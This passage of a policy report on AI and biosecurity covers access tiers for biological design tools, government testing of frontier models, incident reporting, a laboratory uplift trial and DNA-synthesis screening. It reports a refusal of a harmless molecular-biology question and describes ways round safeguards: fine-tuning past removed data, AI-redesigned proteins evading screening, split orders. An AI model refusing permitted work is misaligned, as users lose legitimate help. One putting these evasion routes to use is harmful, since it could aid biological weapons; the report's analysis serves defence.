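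| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not yet validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
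| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user might prove her legitimacy with a university email address at level 2, while a developer handing over a level 4 model might check her grant documents and call a colleague. The working group would probably argue most about these checks. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions, which already vet their staff, because most designs are useless without laboratory work, and that work usually requires an institution or a collaborator. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. One wanted a person to judge legitimacy rather than an automated check.

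Both sides have a point, and hosted services offer a partial solution. Their users don't need to own expensive computers or know how to install the model, so the group could set strict rules for downloads of level 3 and 4 tools and looser ones for hosted access. If some members still objected, the group could send the ministry both versions of the recommendation, with an estimate of how many legitimate scientists each would exclude.

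Any rule the group chooses on access for new users would do little about the eight red tools that are fully open, because their developers can't retrieve copies already downloaded. Removing dangerous data before release provides only limited protection. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got around the gap in Evo 2's training data by training the model further on 110 viruses that infect people. The altered model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

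That leaves at most five red tools, and parts of those may also be public. Of all 57 tools, 47 (82.5%) had at least one open component.

The rule could do more about unreleased tools. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. If the field continues at that pace, many of the most capable tools of 2028 don't exist yet, and a rule covering new models and major upgrades could apply to them from the start. But if people keep improving the old open tools cheaply, restricting new ones will mostly inconvenience honest scientists. Geography also limits the rule, since the 57 tools came from 24 countries.

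A realistic recommendation might therefore ask public funders to make researchers assess a new tool's risk before training it, and to offer level 3 and 4 tools mainly through hosted services. The ministry could impose the requirement as a grant condition. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would help university groups that now post their files online because doing so costs almost nothing.

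Developers would also need a consistent way to determine their tool's level. Carter and Butchello offer examples and risk factors but no scoring method, and NTI plans to develop clearer tiers with others. RAND is building a calculator that would rate a tool based on its features and the developer's release plans, but says the result will not be a safety certificate. A developer who wanted a low rating could make her tool sound less risky than it is, so the funder would have to check at least some of what she reports.

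For the eight open tools, the group would have to tell the ministry that it is too late for a rule on access and that it should look for controls later in the process. Manlangit and colleagues examined 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents on protein engineering and found no enforceable check on a design tool's output until someone tries to turn the design into physical material, which for most people means ordering DNA.

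## Getting information from companies, laboratories and intelligence agencies

Public-private task forces often need information that belongs to a company, a laboratory or an intelligence agency, which can usually refuse to share it. For example, a working group that wanted to examine the most worrying biological design tools would have to ask the compilers of the public index for the tools' names.

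| Channel | Who may refuse | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | The developer | Detailed results, and whatever users do with the model later |
| Classified evaluation | The developer, or the agency that holds the secrets | The questions and most of the answers, even from much of the developer's own staff |
| Voluntary incident reports | The developer | Incidents that it missed or chose not to report |
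| Outside evaluators working inside a company | The developer, except where a contract binds it | Whatever the contract puts off limits |
| Reports required by law | No company that the law covers | Passages redacted as trade secrets, and everything about companies outside the law |
| Congressional subpoenas | Nobody, though companies can go to court and delay | Whatever Congress doesn't know to ask for |

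### Testing before release

American testing of this kind began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute that later became CAISI. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

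Developers often give the centre versions of their models with few or no safeguards. This is important in biology because if a model refuses to discuss a virus, testers find out how good its filter is, but not what someone who got past the filter could learn from the model.

Officials from other agencies can join CAISI's tests and comment on them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. It connects CAISI's testers with people who know about pathogens and weapons. But it has no members from companies or universities, so it is not a public-private body, and biologists outside government have no regular way to tell it that a test looks too easy.

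The centre has published little about biology. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology and described their findings as preliminary. NIST's announcement in May gives the number of evaluations but no results.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies to use the president's preferred term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' copy of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre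 has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewrite by the news aggregator Head Topics, says that one director lasted only days in April and the next a few months.

The agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't order a company to delay a release, so direct access to the White House could help if a test found something urgent. That access also gives a company that dislikes a result someone to complain to. As long as the centre published its work, outsiders could at least compare its findings with the company's claims.

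### Secrets and clearances

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, because some of the best test questions are secret. For example, a question about why an old weapons programme failed would test whether a model could fix the fault, but anyone who read the question would learn what the fault was.

A company that takes part may learn only that its model can produce information it shouldn't. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Clearances also require a sponsor and can take months. Even an engineer with a clearance can't tell colleagues without one why they should change a filter.

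An agency can sometimes share what it knows in a form that isn't secret. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a dangerous nuclear question from a student's, and in 2025 Anthropic announced a filter based on it. A list for biology would be harder to write because vaccine research and weapons research look similar.

That similarity is also one reason the public knows so little about biological weapons, according to participants in a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records two others: states hide these programmes especially carefully, and even the weapons' makers can't be sure how well they would work, because nobody uses them in war.

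The participants defined a threat as capability plus intent. AI companies can measure something close to capability, but they know almost nothing about intent. Participants thought very few terrorist groups want biological weapons, and that those few would still have to store, transport and deliver an agent after making it. If they are right, a task force that relied on a high test score alone would overestimate the threat.

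But intelligence agencies may not know much about intent either. Some participants were sceptical of the official assessments of state programmes because little public information supports them. Buchanan and colleagues leave open whether adversaries' intentions are secrets that a spy might discover or mysteries that perhaps nobody can resolve. When an agency tells a task force nothing, the members can't be sure whether it is withholding information or has none.

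### What developers report

Developers are usually the first to know when something goes wrong with a model in training. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. One recommended step is to notify the government. Members of NIST's consortium commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov, so in this case a public-private body had some say in what the government asks developers to report.

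The practices will produce little information about biological misuse, however, because of how the agencies define an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, in an incident, an AI agent must have taken significant action without instructions and compromised its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have ended that way. An order for DNA that nobody had asked for, placed by an agent running a laboratory's experiments, would probably count. A chatbot tricked into helping someone with a toxin would not, because the agencies treat an action as instructed when an adversary prompts it. Biosecurity specialists worry most about deliberate misuse by people, so a biological task force would have to write its own definition.

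Outsiders working inside a company could learn things that its reports omit, such as which tests the staff dropped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How much these evaluators see will depend on their contracts. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's test results but not its live systems might well have missed the 11 months when the company's bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

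The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposes an independent body to provide accreditation and funding. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since British and American government testers don't work for the companies. But the claim is nearly true of what the American public can read, now that CAISSI has stopped publishing.

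The European Union makes some reporting compulsory. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But they generally have to report biological misuse only after it has caused harm. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

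These laws cover few, if any, biological design tools, because their thresholds depend on computing power or revenue and most such tools come from small teams. The reports go to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, who have their own confidentiality rules and don't automatically share the reports with a task force.

Congress may soon use its own powers to get information from AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November's elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate these companies. A committee can subpoena test results and hear witnesses in private. Politicians prefer televised hearings, but those would be a poor place to discuss how a model helped someone make a toxin.

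Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some information. A developer may have spent a great deal on working out which data to remove before training, and other members of the task force may work for its rivals. An agency could collect each company's figures separately and show members only the combined results, but then members wouldn't know which model needed attention.

### Models outside any agreement

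Most of these channels work only if a government can approach the developer, and often only if the developer wants to cooperate. Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have no testing agreement with CAISI.

A small comparison shows how easily users can switch models when one refuses. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) put a harmless question to several models from its author's colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist. The question was about a method for breaking open the human cells in a patient's sample, which makes the microbes easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the open-weight models all answered. Quick scored the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's report took less than four minutes and cost five cents.

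One question and one grader can't establish which model is best at biology, and a model's answer to a harmless question is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous one. But a researcher blocked by one company could get a good answer elsewhere almost at once, and so could someone intending harm if the open models were equally helpful to them.

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in 2025. But governments can normally start testing only after release, when it is too late to ask for changes.

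### The laboratory trial

Good evidence takes a long time to produce, even when companies cooperate fully. The best evidence on whether LLMs help beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), which was published in February 2026.

Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without these safeguards.

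The five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble two rings of DNA, use the cells to produce a type of virus common in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so.

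A difference of one person is very little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The LLM group did better on several other measures. In it, 69% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded in the LLM group also did so about six days sooner. More of the LLM group reached 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made success less likely, to 2.62.

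*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, well above even the top of that range. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests officials shouldn't rely on computer-based tests alone. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

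Some readers concluded that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In November, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offered a different explanation for part of the result. They and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the LLM group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task.

Before that task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right ones. But many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate in the laboratory was 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

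The effect of the bad advice is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, some of whom might have failed in the lab even with the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, but nobody has repeated the trial with those models.

### How far evidence lags behind the models

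The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial. Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the leading model has changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would have changed three or four times between the last day of the trial and its publication, and nine times by the time of the SecureBio analysis. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable complained that research shaping policy in 2025 used models from 2022. At the same rate, the lead would have changed about 22 times in those three years.

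A task force that met quarterly would do better, but about seven models would take the lead in a year, and four meetings could catch at most four of them while they held it. Some changes of leader wouldn't matter, since the new model may be no better at biology than the old one, but the task force would need test results to know that.

METR suggests running a large trial every six months and using quicker tests for each new model in between. Adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there, and METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A public-private body could help by paying for a permanent team. But METR accepts that the plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release in response to bad results, which rules out open-weight models. Trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and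 success at new research is harder to define.

### How cybersecurity companies share warnings

Companies could report what they see without waiting for a trial, as they have done in cybersecurity for decades. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries set up information sharing and analysis centres, starting with finance in 1999. A bank that finds a malicious file can send the file's digital fingerprint to the centre, which alerts other banks without naming the one that was attacked. Warnings carry colour labels that show how widely recipients may share them, from red (only the people in the conversation) to clear (anyone).

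In 2021, CISA started the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to bring officials and companies into the same discussions. That December, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of systems, and rival security companies pooled their observations with the agency in a shared online channel. Such collaboration depends on officials having time to answer, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

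The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of the legal risk of sharing information about cyberattacks. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack if they first remove irrelevant personal information. It also gives them an antitrust exemption and shields what they tell the government from freedom of information requests. Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025, revived it in November until the end of January, and then extended it to 30 September 2026, so protection for sharing after that date depends on another renewal.

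Legal protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will share information. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for passing on signs of cyberattacks. The department's inspector general found that the number of signs shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one large federal agency had stopped contributing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only cybersecurity. Suppose Anthropic warned a DNA manufacturer that one of the manufacturer's customers had been asking suspicious questions about toxins. If the customer was a vaccine researcher who lost a contract because of the warning, she might sue, and the Act would give Anthropic no defence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but their agreement can't protect them from lawsuits by outsiders. A biological version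 of the Act would have to specify what companies may reveal about a customer, and to whom.

Warnings about biological threats are also harder to share safely than warnings about cyberattacks. A bank can block a malicious file by its digital fingerprint without learning how the attack works, but a useful description of a dangerous protein may reveal most of what someone needs to make it. Banks also face attacks every day, so they soon see what they gain from one another's warnings, whereas biological attacks are so rare that a company could report suspicious users for years without any sign that it had helped.

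### Public and protected reports

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable wanted paired reports, one public and one protected. This approach has some precedent. A participant in the Livermore workshop pointed to the State Department's reports on chemical weapons programmes, which inform public debate without revealing secrets.

American intelligence agencies set a less encouraging precedent in October 2002, when they produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, including biological weapons, and a shorter public paper. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that the public paper had dropped many of the caveats, which made the agencies sound more certain than they were. The paper also left out the Air Force's doubts that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver biological or chemical weapons. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of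 such weapons.

A public report on an AI model could mislead if the developer persuaded the testers to make it more reassuring. To prevent this, the public and protected versions should give the same conclusion, the same degree of confidence and any dissent. For a test involving toxins, the public version could also name the model and say how much it helped. The protected version would contain the questions, the answers and the steps where the model helped.

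The laboratory trial suggests that the public version could be fairly detailed. Hong and colleagues published their methods and the success rate for each task after an advisory board considered the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. A task force that copied this arrangement should keep the companies out of the decision to publish, though it might ask them to check for dangerous details.

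A larger risk is that the public version never appears. CAISI can stop publishing and still brief other agencies in private. A task force could write into the testing agreement that results must be published within 30 days of a model's release, and give an inspector general access to both the public and private versions to confirm that they match. Some developers might refuse to be tested on those terms, but the task force could disclose that they refused.

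## From finding to rule: the screening of DNA orders

A report on a dangerous capability does little good unless it leads someone to change a filter, a contract or a law. Companies that make DNA to order have acted on such warnings longer than anyone else whose work touches AI in biology. They began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, before any government told them how. The United States issued its first screening rule with serious penalties in November 2026.

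### What happens to an order

Suppose the university team developing a vaccine uploads the gene for its viral protein to a supplier's website. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It usually finds the closest known match for each stretch of the order and raises a flag if that match belongs to an organism on a government control list. Looking for the closest match reduces false alarms, because many genes that keep a cell running are nearly identical in dangerous bacteria and their harmless relatives.

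The supplier also checks the customer. It confirms that the laboratory exists, that the person placing the order works there, and that neither is on an official list of barred buyers. It would question a request to ship the DNA to a private house.

The vaccine team's order will probably raise a flag because it does contain a gene from a dangerous virus. An employee trained in biology then reviews the match, and may ask the team what the gene is for or call the university's biosafety office. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening group, agree to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the DNA. If they aren't, it can refuse the order and, in the United States, report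 it to the FBI. If the supplier refuses the order without reporting it, the buyer can still try another company.

Screening DNA orders costs money. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, complains that screening delays some of them and occasionally means turning away revenue.

### The industry writes its own rules

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which showed that someone could obtain a virus without having a sample of it. Private groups responded first. By the mid-2000s they had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Many suppliers still didn't check their orders. In 2006 the Guardian, a British newspaper, had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered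 to a house in London, and the company that made it hadn't realised what it was.

That year the US biosecurity advisory board, which would later review the H5N1 papers, recommended that the government write screening guidance. The companies set their own standard before the government did, after arguing about how much screening they could afford. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed checking orders automatically against a fixed list, with no human review. A rival group of mainly German companies objected that a person had to look at doubtful orders. In November the two suppliers and three other large companies announced the IGSC, with a common protocol that included human review. The stricter standard won in this case, though competition between private standards could easily have favoured the cheaper one.

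The Department of Health and Human Services issued its guidance on 13 October 2010, in an announcement titled *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010). *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the first national guidance of its kind. The guidance recommended that suppliers check the sequence and the customer, and follow up if either raised a concern. According to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was voluntary and created no new regulations.

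In *Double-Edged DNA*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker favored voluntary guidelines, with government encouragement, over regulations, which he thought were too slow to write and change.

Regulation is slow, but the voluntary documents were slow to change too. The IGSC had updated its protocol only once by 2019. The government didn't revise its 2010 guidance until 2023, even though that guidance concentrated on whole genomes of listed agents and buyers could increasingly assemble a genome from fragments. The 2023 version covered more kinds of DNA and RNA. It also recommended that customers vet anyone they passed sensitive material to, and that makers of benchtop synthesisers build in a check on what the machines produce, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

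Other organisations tried to make screening cheaper and more uniform. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism. A supplier that can't afford a commercial product can use it to check orders, though it still has to pay someone to investigate the ones the software flags. The International Organization for Standardization has published requirements for sequence screening in its ISO 20688 series. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* finds that notable gaps in the existing standards and guidelines lead suppliers to assess risk inconsistently.

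Outsiders can't tell how many suppliers screen their orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses an IBBIS map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that the public can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers in poorer countries don't have to screen only because their governments have never dealt with the question. If so, free software and advice might persuade more of them than threats would.

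### The flaw that AI exposed

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI design tools could exploit this. They worked entirely on computers, with more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the screening software could not reliably detect the altered versions.

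Horvitz and Wittmann then borrowed a procedure from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. They brought in four developers of screening software (Aclid, Battelle, IBBIS and RTX BBN), two DNA manufacturers (Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies) and a researcher at the University of Birmingham. They also alerted US officials and the IGSC. The group kept the flaw confidential while the developers worked on improvements, then tested the software again.

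*Science* published the results in October 2025. By then the screening companies had shipped their fixes, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. Before the fixes, the tools' performance varied widely, and some missed a large share of the altered sequences. Afterwards, the tools caught on average about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work.

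The 97% figure excludes the versions that looked less likely to work, based on computer models rather than laboratory tests. The developers also knew what kind of sequence they had to catch. An attacker using a newer design tool might produce a kind of sequence that the improved software had never been tested on.

The flaw may also have been less dangerous than it sounds. Scientists at NIST, working with Microsoft and Twist, ran laboratory tests on harmless proteins and found that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Those tools have improved since, so the early fix still looks like a sensible precaution.

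The data that would let other scientists check the study's result could also help someone evade screening. The group therefore left the sensitive data and some of the code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, which reviews who wants them and why before releasing anything. Applicants can get different levels of access depending on their needs. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement. Officials had tried and failed to set up something similar for the H5N1 papers. This time, the data belonged to a private group from the start, and a non-profit was ready to look after them.

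The group resembled a small task force with the unusually narrow job of fixing a specific flaw. Its members included the people who maintained the software, so nobody had to persuade a parent body to adopt a recommendation. The officials knew about the flaw but had a minor role. The fix didn't depend on their authority, and none of them could make a supplier install it. The project also left DNA companies that didn't screen orders as vulnerable as before.

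### Screening as a condition of federal money

While the Microsoft group was working in private, the White House tried to get more suppliers to screen at all. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's 2023 order had called for, presented screening as a way to limit AI-enabled misuse of biotechnology. The framework recommended that suppliers screen but put the obligation on their federally funded customers. It covered purchases of DNA-making machines as well as DNA, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

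*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of screening that the White House planned. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, against lists of controlled agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check sequences of 50 or more. They would also have to look for sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if these didn't come from a listed agent, and for short orders that could be joined into a longer, dangerous sequence.

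On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump issued an executive order giving the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed without a replacement, and the old October date remained in place. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of their function, but that guidance on how to do so had not appeared. Companies that spent money on better screening that autumn had to guess what the government would want.

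The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding, including those who get it through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

- run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that NIST has verified;
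- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines. The new policy also covers their use: a machine must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for their own screening, but NIST will attack the screening systems to find their weak points. It will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences.

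Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. This should help with buyers who try another company after one refuses them. It could also burden vaccine researchers, whose legitimate orders often contain genes from dangerous viruses. NIST has yet to standardise the procedures and timelines for these reports.

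A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for further funding. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to stop staff from buying DNA wherever it is cheapest. Institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, as with the July policy on high-risk research.

The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what several scientists told the journal *Science* about it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money for it. That could delay everything else, because suppliers can't use a verified screening system until NIST has verified one.

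Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy too, but worried that buyers could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide minimum and spread them among suppliers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), whose organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening, share part of this concern in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate, because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. They want to screen ever shorter fragments and to secure the benchtop machines that make them. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

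Gigi Gronvall, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Britain, Europe and the rest of the market

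Britain published screening guidance in October 2024. Like the American guidance of 2010 and 2023, it is voluntary. It covers suppliers and users of synthetic DNA, as well as makers of benchtop synthesis machines.

The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it included DNA screening in its proposed Biotech Act. Under the proposal, companies selling potentially dangerous synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU would have to check that each customer had a legitimate need, whether it was a university with a public grant or a private laboratory. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on the text before it becomes law, and they can still weaken it.

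| Instrument | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Suppliers; from 2023, also customers and makers of benchtop machines | No | Nothing under the guidance |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | As a funding condition, until the 2025 order reopened it | Risk to federal funding |
| US policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | As a funding condition, with full force in October 2027 | Loss of funding for up to five years; possible False Claims Act liability |
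| UK guidance, 2024 | Suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines | No | Nothing under the guidance |
| EU proposal, 2025 | Companies selling in the EU, whoever their customers are | Only if it becomes law | Penalties under national law |

American rules could still influence suppliers elsewhere. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet the American standard, and once it has built a screening system, it may find it simpler to screen every order. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) think market access could spread screening around the world in this way. They also warn of regulatory capture. The largest suppliers know most about screening and will naturally advise NIST on its standards, and they may not object to a certificate that small competitors can't afford.

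The United States cannot use access to its market to influence a DNA supplier that has no American customers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks. Screening is a promising subject for those talks because it puts almost no burden on AI developers, and neither government benefits when unvetted customers can order fragments of smallpox DNA.

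### Is voluntary screening good enough?

The IGSC has long claimed that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. If 80% of orders go to suppliers that screen, and their software catches 97% of dangerous ones, the chance of catching a dangerous order placed at random is:

0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776, or 77.6%.

A total of 77.6% would be quite good for a voluntary system. The remaining 22.4% consists mostly of orders that nobody checks. Persuading every other supplier to use the existing software would raise the total by 19.4 percentage points, to 97%, whereas perfect software at the suppliers that already screen would raise it by only 2.4 points, to 80%.

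The 77.6% figure also assumes that the buyer chooses a supplier at random. A buyer who deliberately picks one that doesn't screen is never caught, however good the other suppliers' software is. Voluntary screening is therefore more likely to catch a careless student, who will probably use the laboratory's usual supplier, than someone planning an attack, who has good reason to look for one that doesn't screen.

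Even a buyer who chooses suppliers at random can try again after a refusal. If nobody passes on a warning and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three orders gets through is about 53%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because different companies' software will often flag the same sequence. Still, reporting a suspicious order matters as much as refusing it, because a refused buyer can go to another supplier. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for suppliers that share information with one another, similar to the protection American companies have had for sharing signs of cyberattacks.

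Both inputs to the calculation are generous. The IGSC's 80% is a share of capacity, which a few large companies can dominate, but a determined buyer needs only one small supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of companies, rather than of capacity, will screen both orders and customers by 2030, a target that would make little sense if they were already close to it.

The 97% comes from a computer test of improved software, and a test with real orders went much worse. In 2023 Esvelt and two colleagues, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The result suggests that a skilled buyer could get past screening much more often than the sum implies. It doesn't mean that suppliers miss 95% of ordinary dangerous orders, because selling those fragments was legal and the researchers had designed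 the orders to be hard to spot.

Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures written so that such a buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The new American policy makes this harder because universities need to know which suppliers have certificates. If NIST or anyone else publishes a list, it will also help people find the companies that aren't on it. Requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove the problem.

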